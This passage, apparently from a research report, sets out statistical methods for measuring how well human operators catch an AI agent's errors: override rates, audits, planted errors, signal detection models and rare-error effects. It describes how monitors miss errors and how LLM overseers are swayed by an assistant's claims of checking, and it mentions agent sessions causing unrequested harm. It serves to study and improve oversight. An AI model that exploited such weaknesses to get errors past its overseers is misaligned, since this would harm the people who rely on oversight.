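*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate may mean that doctors are filtering out useless warnings or ignoring real dangers.

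Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that the override rate was among the most common measures, but only three reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate. They recommend measuring alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires someone to judge the responses as well as count them.

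*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by Poly, Islam and colleagues, describes how pharmacists, doctors or nurses in hospitals compare overridden warnings with the patient's chart and use written criteria to judge whether each override was appropriate. In one intensive care study in the review, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. At those rates, 1,000 warnings would result in 826 appropriate overrides, 104 inappropriate ones and 70 accepted warnings whose correctness is unknown.

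If "appropriate" means that the warning was wrong, q1 is between 92% (826 out of 896), if all 70 accepted warnings were wrong, and 100%, if all were right. The range for q0 is much wider, from 60% to 100%. The range for q1 is narrow because doctors accepted so few warnings. Operators who supervise an AI agent approve nearly everything, so if only their interventions are checked, q1 could have almost any value.

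Even this calculation is generous, because reviewers may accept a reason such as "will monitor" when the warning was correct. High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their judgments are right. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappas ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Yet in two studies with kappas of about 0.9, reviewers rated overrides of drug-interaction warnings as appropriate 12% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The warnings and hospitals differed, but the reviewers may also have used different criteria.

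### Auditing approved decisions

The most direct way to find missed errors is to check a random sample of approvals. An expert judges each sampled action, preferably with some blocked actions mixed in and without knowing what the operator decided. The researcher then calculates

estimated misses = share of sampled approvals that were wrong × number of approvals

q1 = catches / (catches + estimated misses)

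Suppose the expert in the running example checks 1,000 of the 9,390 approvals and finds nine wrong actions. That gives an estimate of 85 misses across all the approvals, so the estimated catch rate is 120 out of 205, or 0.59. The 95% confidence interval for nine in 1,000 runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%, which puts the catch rate between 0.43 and 0.76. Precision depends mainly on the number of errors found, so halving the width of the interval would take roughly 4,000 checks.

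The expert also has to be very accurate. If they mark 1% of the correct actions as errors, they will report about 19 errors instead of nine, and the estimated catch rate will fall to 0.40. A second expert should therefore recheck every action that the first one marks as an error.

An audit can be more efficient if it concentrates on approvals that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose operators gave 2,000 of the approvals in under two seconds. The expert checks 500 of these and finds 15 errors, then checks 500 of the 7,390 slower approvals and finds one. Scaling each group's errors up to the full group gives an estimated 60 + 15 = 75 misses and a catch rate of 0.62. If the researcher instead applied the combined rate of 16 errors in 1,000 to all 9,390 approvals, the estimated catch rate would be too low, at 0.44.

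A sample of only suspicious cases is not enough to estimate how often operators override a machine. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These percentages are weak evidence of how often users in general approve harmful actions, because the sample leaves out unflagged sessions.

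### Comparing operators who receive similar cases

Checking only the blocks is enough to compare operators who receive similar cases, and it takes much less work than checking approvals. Suppose two people share the job in the running example, and the system randomly assigns 5,000 actions to each. An expert checks their blocks and finds that one operator caught 75 wrong actions and the other caught 45.

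The expected number of catches per action is e × q1. Random assignment makes e about the same for both operators, so the ratio of their catch rates is about 45/75, or 0.6. The better operator's catch rate is at most 1, so the other's is probably no higher than about 0.6. But the counts are small, so the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

The company could learn more by having both operators judge the same actions independently. If one catches 75 errors and the other 45, with 34 in common, the estimated total is 75 × 45 / 34, or about 99 errors, including those that both missed. This assumes that an error one operator catches is no easier than average for the other to catch. In practice some errors are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap. With 40 errors in common, the estimate would fall to about 84, and the company would overestimate the share of errors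 each operator catches.

When cases are not randomly assigned, operators' override rates may differ because their cases differ. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Doctors overrode 4% of the warnings in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They also overrode 60% of warnings for patients who had already taken such a painkiller and 4% for those who had not. The difference between departments may arise because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs.

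### An accidental test in child welfare

Sometimes a technical fault creates known errors in live work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" a call about possible child abuse or neglect for investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the case was labelled a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

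In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. A glitch had given the model wrong inputs, many of them false zeros. They recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Workers screened in 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, which means they overrode the label in 34% of them. They overrode it in 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake. The needless-intervention rate must be somewhat below 34%, because that figure includes the wrong labels, which workers overrode more often. Workers therefore showed some ability to tell wrong labels from right ones, but still followed 57% of the wrong ones.

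They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those with underestimated scores and about 30% of the others. For cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score made hardly any difference, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the other information workers had, including the call itself and the county's records, where the correct values were still visible. Workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. Someone who ignored the scores would also have screened in more of the underestimated cases, because those families looked riskier in the records. But the scores did have some influence. Before the tool arrived, workers screened in 58% of cases that met the criteria for the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. We can't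 expect operators who see only the score to do as well.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, which may itself be wrong about the child. Some scores differed only because information about the family changed later. Some independent evidence suggests that workers made good choices. Among investigations with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores and 15% of the others. No such outcome exists for the families that workers screened out, so this evidence can't reveal the dangerous cases they missed either.

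### Planting errors in live work

Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that airports could learn almost nothing from their records about how many the security screeners miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener detects it and gives the screener feedback.

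The main result is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that screeners detect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at a European airport. Earlier studies found rates between about 80% and 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

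The hit rate corresponds to a catch rate, although the X-ray machine makes no decision for the screener to override. The hit rate leaves out false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. It also applies only to the kinds of threat in the image library, and to screeners who regularly see such images. People miss more threats when threats are rare, and the system is partly meant to counteract this by making them more common.

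Planted threats that look artificial can make the hit rate too high. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags and suitcases. An airport could therefore get a more realistic estimate by reporting the hit rate for bags separately.

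The results also have to reach the people who analyse them. GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2016 that in every year it examined, some airports had failed to send their projection results to the national database. It also reported that the Transportation Security Administration had found that pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes, which used role players, were unreliable.

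The company in the running example could likewise add 100 wrong actions to the 10,000 real ones, half payments and half file actions, and make sure that none takes effect if the operator approves it. If the operator blocks 60, the catch rate is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.70. This estimate is more precise than one from auditing 1,000 approvals, and the share of wrong actions rises only from 2% to 3%. However, it depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the agent's own. An occasional audit of real approvals can reveal types of error that the company never thought to plant.

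### Estimating from on-call records

Another approach uses records of whether someone was in a position to intervene. *SecODD*, the proposal for network-defence agents mentioned earlier, distinguishes four levels of autonomy: the agent only gives advice, takes reversible actions, takes high-impact actions, or is suspended. For each level, Kang and colleagues would use acknowledgement logs, tests of the override channel and on-call records to estimate the chance that a qualified person could override the agent in time.

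They do not specify how to combine these records. One simple way is to multiply the rates. Suppose that in the running example a qualified operator is on call 98% of the time, the override channel works in 99% of tests, and the operator acknowledges 90% of requests within two minutes. If these are independent, the probability that all three happen is 0.87. But the operator blocks only 45% of wrong actions and 4% of right ones within that time.

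| Within two minutes (invented) | Probability |
|---|---|
| A qualified operator is on call, can override and acknowledges the request | 0.87 |
| The operator blocks an action, right or wrong | 0.048 |
| The operator blocks a wrong action | 0.45 |

The proposed records give the first figure, while the definition in *SecODD* describes the second. Measuring how well oversight protects the network requires the third. The estimate leaves out whether the operator recognises the error and decides to act on it.

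The audit rule in *SecODD* has a related weakness. Oversight passes if 95% of overrides arrive within the time limit and two people have approved each high-impact action. The rule times only the overrides that occur, so an operator who misses most errors but blocks the rest quickly can meet the time requirement.

On-call records can still show that intervention was impossible. In one scenario, an agent mistakes a clock fault for an attack and locks legitimate users out across an organisation. The alert reaches a human only after the lockout, so oversight fails the audit. Kang and colleagues also call for regular override rehearsals. If some rehearsals included an unannounced wrong action with its effects disabled, they would provide data on the catch rate and on whether the override channel works.

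## Turning answers and decisions into probabilities

In the running example, operators catch 60% of wrong actions and block 5% of right ones. Those rates describe how one group behaved under one set of instructions. To predict what the same people would do if their employer asked them to be stricter, a researcher needs a model of how they decide. The researcher also needs to know how precise the rates are and how much they vary between people and situations.

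### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on the reliable detection of errors and propose studying it with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every machine decision leaves the operator with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so a right payment to an unfamiliar supplier may look worse than a wrong payment to a familiar one. The operator intervenes whenever the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, two numbers describe the operator:

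d' = z(q1) − z(q0)

c = −½ [z(q1) + z(q0)]

Here z converts a rate into a normal deviate, as in the method of paired comparisons. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. An operator who cannot tell wrong decisions from right ones has a d' of 0. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages, so a high c means the operator wants strong evidence before intervening.

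For the operators in the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d' of 1.90 and a c of 0.70. The same formulas work in reverse:

q1 = Φ(d'/2 − c) and q0 = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a given point. If d' stays at 1.90 and only the criterion moves, the two rates rise and fall together.

| Criterion c | q1 | q0 | Wrong actions blocked, of 200 | Right actions blocked, of 9,800 |
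|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 80 | 155 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 120 | 490 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 155 | 1,228 |
| −0.3 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 179 | 2,530 |

Moving the criterion from 0.7 to 0.2 catches 35 more wrong actions and blocks 738 more right ones. The best criterion depends on how common wrong actions are and how bad it is to miss one or to block a right one.

The separation is useful because new incentives change the stakes for operators without changing what they can see. If the company introduces a bonus for catching errors, d' should stay about the same while c falls. Suppose the override rate in the log then rises from 6.1% to 13.8%. If 2% of actions are still wrong and d' is still 1.90, the company can calculate, without auditing any approvals, that the new criterion is 0.2 and the catch rate is 0.77.

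The calculation fails if operators respond to the bonus by blocking more actions without reading them. Random extra blocks would produce the same 13.8% override rate with a catch rate of only 0.63. Planting a few dozen errors after the change would help to show whether the catch rate matches the calculation or is closer to 0.63.

Predicting the new criterion from the size of the bonus alone is riskier. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research showing that people who work with automatic warnings shift their criterion in the right direction when the aid signals a problem, but not far enough. A forecast that assumes ideal operators will therefore probably exaggerate the effect of an incentive. The criterion also tends to rise when errors are rare, while sensitivity changes little, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The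 role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. If 20% of the actions in an experiment are wrong, its d' is thus a safer guide than its c to ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

Sensitivity and criterion also help to explain why one operator catches more errors than another. In the earlier example of two people who share the job, the first has a q1 of 0.75 and a q0 of 0.07, and the second has 0.45 and 0.03. Their sensitivities are 2.15 and 1.76, and their criteria are 0.40 and 1.00. If the second operator adopted the first one's criterion, their catch rate would rise to 0.68 and their needless-intervention rate to 0.10. Most of the 30-point gap in catch rate therefore comes from reluctance to block, and training in spotting errors would address only the rest.

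When each operator sees few cases, some may catch every error or block no right action, which gives a rate of 1 or 0 and makes z infinite. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. An operator who catches all ten wrong actions and blocks none of 40 right ones then has rates of 10.5/11 and 0.5/41, and a d' of 3.9. That figure depends heavily on the correction, so it shows little more than that the operator did very well on these 50 cases. Peh and colleagues also recommend placing true but surprising statements among the errors, so that operators do not score well merely by being suspicious.

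Langer and colleagues extend the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. To use it this way, a researcher first has to choose a standard for whether an individual output is fair. The experiment with recruiters and bankers had no such standard.

### When errors differ in difficulty

The formula for d' requires the impressions of wrong and right decisions to have the same spread, which is doubtful if some errors are obvious and others nearly invisible. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this assumption with 31 professional airport screeners. The screeners judged 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a prohibited item. They followed one instruction to decide as usual and another to report an item on less evidence.

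If d' measured ability alone, the instruction should not have affected it. In fact d' fell when the screeners became readier to report an item, both for items they knew from training and for new ones. Eye-tracking data suggested that the instruction had changed how they decided and not how well they searched. Another measure, which allows for unequal spreads, stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(q1) − s × z(q0)]

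where s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a prohibited item. Sterchi and colleagues used an s of 0.6, the value that earlier studies had suggested, and estimated it at 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners.

If s were 0.6 in the running example, operators who loosened their criterion until they blocked 13% of right actions would catch 71% of wrong ones, rather than the forecast 77%. The company would catch 22 more wrong actions, rather than 35 more, with the same number of needless blocks.

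To estimate s, a researcher needs several pairs of q1 and q0 from the same operators at different criteria. The quickest way to get these pairs is to ask operators how sure they are. A six-point scale from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong" gives five pairs in one session, because each boundary between adjacent answers can serve as a criterion. This method assumes, as the theory does, that confidence and decisions come from the same impression. A researcher can avoid that assumption by changing the payments, the instructions or the share of errors instead, but each pair then requires a separate condition.

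Using a value of s from another task is risky. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* reports a median of 0.86 in a detection experiment, well above the figure for baggage. Where nobody has measured s, Sterchi and colleagues advise baggage researchers to report dₐ with an s of 0.5 alongside d', which at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the value assumed for s.

Analysing different kinds of error separately also helps. For payments, with hit and false-alarm rates of 0.80 and 0.10, d' is 2.12 and c is 0.22. For file actions, with rates of 0.40 and 0.045, d' is 1.44 and c is 0.97. The operators find wrong file actions harder to recognise than wrong payments, and want more evidence before blocking a file action. If they applied the criterion for payments to file actions, they would catch 69% of the wrong ones but also block 17% of the right ones.

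### Same accuracy, different criterion

Many evaluations report accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct. If the machine is wrong in half of the cases, an operator with a q1 of 0.70 and a q0 of 0.10 is accurate 80% of the time, and so is one with 0.90 and 0.30. Both have a d' of 1.81, but c is 0.38 for the first and −0.38 for the second. An employer who looked only at accuracy would not see that the first operator misses three times as many errors as the second.

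*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found in an online experiment that the design of an AI tool can shift the criterion in this way. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. One group worked alone, and the others had help, in one of four forms, from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

| Help from the AI | Change in c, compared with no AI |
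|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the change. In the running example, a shift of the same size, 0.34, towards blocking would raise q1 from 0.60 to 0.72 and q0 from 0.05 to 0.10.

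A "hit" in this experiment means spotting a theme, not catching an error by the AI. To measure oversight, one would have to sort the answers by whether the AI was right and count how often people rejected its advice in each case. Each person also made only ten judgments in training and ten in the test, which is few for estimating sensitivity, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in d'. Benk and Miller report that people who knew more about the task had a higher d' but did not differ in criterion, and conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were lay people, so this is weak evidence about professional operators.

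The criterion can also shift when AI systems do the overseeing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject recommendations by an AI assistant, half of which contained a planted error. They varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done in its account of its work. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the account. But the most susceptible overseer rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw a detailed one. Two of the five models hardly changed.

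Chen and colleagues interpret the result as a shift in criterion with no loss of sensitivity. Needless rejections clearly rose, but the catch rate was too close to 100% to show whether sensitivity stayed the same. Catch rates of 99.9% and 99.999% look the same in a few hundred trials, yet they differ by 1.2 in d'. To separate sensitivity from criterion, researchers should use errors that operators sometimes miss.

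### Three hundred decisions by thirty people

The study in the running example has 300 decisions on wrong actions, of which operators blocked 180. If these were 300 independent decisions, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from 0.54 to 0.66. But they come from only thirty operators, so they are not independent. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

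where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. Dividing 300 by 3.7 leaves an effective sample of about 81, and the interval widens to between 0.49 and 0.71.

Researchers have to estimate the correlation from data. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range, but these are for different students grouped by class, and ten decisions by one person may well be more alike. A researcher can check by comparing the thirty operators' individual catch rates. If all operators were equally good, chance alone would give those rates a standard deviation of about 0.15. A standard deviation of 0.30 means that the variance is roughly 3.7 times what chance would produce, and that ratio is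 the design effect.

More decisions per person help little. If each of the thirty operators judged 100 wrong actions instead of ten, the study would have 3,000 decisions, but the effective sample would grow only from 81 to 98. Recruiting sixty operators for five wrong actions each keeps the total at 300 and raises the effective sample to 136. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out the extreme case, in which all the patients of a medical practice are identical and there is no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

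The choice of cases creates the same problem. If all thirty operators see the same ten wrong actions, the study may provide a lot of information about those ten but little about the agent's other errors. Giving each operator a different selection from a larger pool reduces this risk without taking more of the operators' time.

Differences between operators also affect what the average means. Suppose half of the operators catch 90% of errors and half catch 30%, for an average of 60%. A company then has the same person check every action twice. Even if the second look is completely fresh, the good operators would catch 99% of errors and the poor ones 51%, for an average of 75%. Calculating from the 60% average would overstate this as 84%, because it assumes that two checks miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

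Assigning the second check to another operator, chosen at random, brings the figure back to 84% if all errors are equally hard to catch, but in the running example they are not. If every operator caught 80% of wrong payments and 40% of wrong file actions, two independent checks would catch 96% of the payments and 64% of the file actions, or 80% overall. Anyone who models several layers of oversight with a single average will therefore overestimate what the extra layers add.

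### A model with room for individual operators

A researcher could calculate a separate catch rate for each operator, but ten cases per person make those rates very noisy. Pooling everyone ignores real differences. Hierarchical logistic regression is a compromise that estimates the typical operator, the spread between operators and each individual at the same time:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (α + aᵢ) + (β + bᵢ) × w

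Here p is the probability that operator i blocks an action, and w is 1 if the action is wrong and 0 if it is right. The values α and β describe the typical operator, and aᵢ and bᵢ are operator i's differences from the typical operator in general readiness to block and in the ability to tell wrong actions from right ones, respectively. The model assumes these differences follow a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. With α at −2.94 and β at 3.35, the typical operator blocks 5% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones.

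The model pulls extreme results towards the group average, and does so more strongly when there is little data on a person. A simpler calculation shows roughly how much. With a correlation of 0.3, the group average has the same weight as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, extra observations. An operator who caught all ten errors then gets an estimate of 0.92 instead of 1.00, and one who caught three of the ten gets 0.36 instead of 0.30.

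In the statistical language R, the formula is `blocked ~ wrong + (wrong | operator)`, adapted from *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception. Adding `+ (1 | action)` allows for some actions being blocked more often than others. Small studies often have too little data to estimate so many terms. The perception study dropped individual differences in sensitivity from the model if the software warned that the data were insufficient to estimate them.

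Replacing log(p / (1 − p)) with z(p) turns the regression into a signal detection model in which β is d'. The meaning of α depends on how right and wrong actions are coded. If they are coded 0 and 1, as in *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, α is z(q0), or −1.64 in the running example. If they are coded −½ and ½, as in *The Modified Imitation Game*, α is −c, or −0.70 in the same example. Some papers also call −z(q0) the criterion, so it helps to check the coding before comparing values of c across studies.

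The catch rate for the typical operator differs from the average rate across operators. If one operator catches 90% of errors and another catches 30%, the midpoint on the regression's scale corresponds to 66%, while the average is 60%. A model of how many errors get through needs the average, so the researcher should calculate each operator's probability and then average them.

### Correcting survey answers

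Operators' estimates of their own catch rate are much more useful if some of those operators also take part in an experiment. For example, 200 operators of the invented agent could answer a survey, and 30 of them, chosen at random, could then judge ten wrong actions each.

| Stated catch rate (invented) | Average answer | Operators in the experiment | Errors caught | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
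| Below 0.90 | 0.77 | 12 | 54 of 120 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 or more | 0.93 | 18 | 126 of 180 | 0.70 |

Both groups are far too optimistic, but the more confident operators catch more. If the 200 survey answers split evenly between the groups, the average stated rate is 0.85 and the corrected estimate is the average of 0.45 and 0.70, about 0.58. That is slightly below the 0.60 from the experiment alone, because confident operators happened to make up 60% of the experiment but only half of the survey.

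With more data, a regression can replace the two groups:

log odds of catching an error = −1.12 + 0.76 × log odds of the stated rate

These values fit the table, since the formula gives 0.55 for someone who says 0.85. If operators' answers were accurate, the first number would be 0 and the second would be 1. A second number near 0 would mean that the survey contains no information about who catches more. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so the researcher has to move them slightly inwards or go back to groups.

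The correction cannot be more precise than the experiment it is based on. If twelve people make ten decisions each, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 120 decisions are equivalent to about 32 independent ones. The rate of 0.45 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.62.

The correction may also not carry over to another situation. In the jigsaw experiment described by Dunning, students did not foresee that being in a group would make them less helpful. A correction based on students who were alone would therefore have left the predictions for the group far too high. If the company wants to use survey answers about a new screen, at least some of the operators in the experiment should work with that screen.

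### Probabilities that depend on the situation

An operator's chance of catching a wrong action of a given type can vary with the circumstances, which even a separate catch rate for each operator doesn't capture. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, participants fixed a larger share of the hidden defects right after a visible failure. The simplest way to allow for such effects is to add the circumstances to the regression, such as the payment amount, the queue length, or whether the agent's previous action visibly failed.

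Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, start from a theory of why people intervene. They study a person who watches a robot and can take over the controls at any time, but has to decide before seeing what the robot will do next. In their model,

probability of intervening = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − effort)

The value of an action is how much it contributes to the task from that point on. The expected value of the robot's action depends on what the person thinks the robot will do. The full model averages the formula over the actions the person might choose, giving better actions more weight because the person is more likely to choose them.

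Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the idea with a household robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. In an example with invented numbers, the person's own action is better than the robot's by 2 for the glass jar and by 0.5 for the plastic one, and the effort of intervening is 1. The probabilities of intervening are then Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. Doubling the effort lowers them to 0.50 and 0.07.

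The formula also gives a precise meaning to automation bias. An operator who wrongly believes that the robot will do the right thing expects a high value from its action, so they see little to gain by intervening and let the error happen. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people accurately predict what the robot will do, which they name as a limitation. The model as they use it therefore leaves out one of the main reasons oversight fails.

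In a test of the model, ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit an eight-sided block through a hole. They first watched the robot make three attempts, so they knew roughly what it could do. They then intervened about 30 to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network without the theory, and better than always predicting that nobody would intervene.

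This is encouraging evidence that stakes and expectations matter, but the fitted numbers don't measure effort, because Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort term by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150. In the simulations, they chose it to keep interventions below 30%. The model also accounts only for the current moment, although, as they acknowledge, people sometimes wait to see whether a robot will recover before they take over.

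*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger dataset, recorded from 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an AI agent in their browser, such as finding a flight within a budget. Users could let the agent proceed, pause it or take over. They stepped in to correct mistakes, but also when the agent went against a preference they had never mentioned or got stuck on a drop-down menu, so an intervention in these data often doesn't mean that the user caught a mistake.

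Guo and colleagues sorted the users into four groups by how often and how late they intervened, how many steps they took themselves, and whether they handed control back. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and took turns with the agent, and "collaborative" users made short, early corrections before returning control.

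The researchers then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The table shows results for 251 test steps, and users intervened at 37 of them. The counts and d' values are calculated from the rates Guo and colleagues report.

| Predictor | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no intervention" | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
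| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on these data | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 1.00 |

The trained model is no more accurate than a rule that never predicts an intervention. Its d' shows that it can partly distinguish steps with an intervention from steps without one, since half of its 16 alarms were correct when only 15% of the steps had an intervention. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. The test is also small, so even if all steps were independent, the share of interventions that the model can predict could be anywhere from about 11% to 37%.

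New users may be harder to predict. Guo and colleagues split the data by task, so the same person's tasks could appear in both the training and the test set. They also excluded hands-off users, because those users' data contained no interventions to predict. These users are especially important to include when estimating how often people oversee an agent.

The dataset also does not provide a ready intervention rate. Its totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps put the human share at 35%, but a table in the same paper gives 22% for the standard tasks and 16% for the tasks that users chose themselves. Anyone who needs the rate should recount it from the logs.

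Guo and colleagues also used their predictions in an agent that asks for help only when an intervention seems likely. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version. Such an agent may well be more pleasant to use, but it is trained to predict when people intervene, which can differ from when they should. If users tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the training data contain few interventions on it, and the agent will rarely ask for help with it.

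## Why the estimates change between people, days and settings

The catch rate of 0.60 in the running example comes from a single session in which one action in five was wrong and the operators knew they were in a study. In their normal work, one action in fifty is wrong, the day is long, and nobody has told them they are being tested. Each of these differences can change the catch rate, even if the people and the screen stay the same.

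### Rare errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7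 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The usual explanation is that rarity raises the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a very large shift in criterion (standardised difference 1.80) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average probably overestimates the shift somewhat, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts. The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most operators get no such feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate the effect.

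A higher criterion does not fully account for the mammography results. False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the criterion had changed, a fall of that size would imply a miss rate of about 17% in the clinic, well below the 30% that Evans and colleagues observed. The rest may be due to inattention, some other difference between the clinic and the laboratory, or chance, since the clinic miss rate is based on 50 cancers.

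The frequency of each kind of error matters, as well as the total frequency. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. In the running example, wrong payments make up 1% of all actions, and players still did well at about that frequency. But one kind of wrong payment, such as a transfer to a supplier's old account, might come up only once in 2,000 actions, or 0.05% of the time.

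When people work with machine advice, the machine's mistakes are the rare events they have to notice. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), 208 people looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around the target. The AI was right in 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. When it boxed the wrong shape, people only had to look inside the box to see the mistake. People with the 95% accurate AI overlooked significantly more of these mistakes than people with the 50% accurate one, but each person in the 95% group was shown only two. The trend was similar but not significant in a second experiment, with AIs that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate.

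There is better evidence that rare targets make people depend more on what a machine marks. Earlier work had suggested that people tend to miss targets the machine fails to mark. In *Worse in real life*, Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020) used an artificial task modelled on breast screening and found that this tendency was stronger when targets were rare. An interactive version of the machine avoided the problem.

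The wording of the advice matters too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 people search mammograms, 10% of which showed a cancer. The machine flagged two thirds of the cancers, and people missed more of the cancers it didn't flag than of those it did. This gap was larger when every unflagged image carried a message that cancer was absent or unlikely than when unflagged images carried no message. If an agent labels its routine payments "verified", people might therefore catch fewer of the errors in them.

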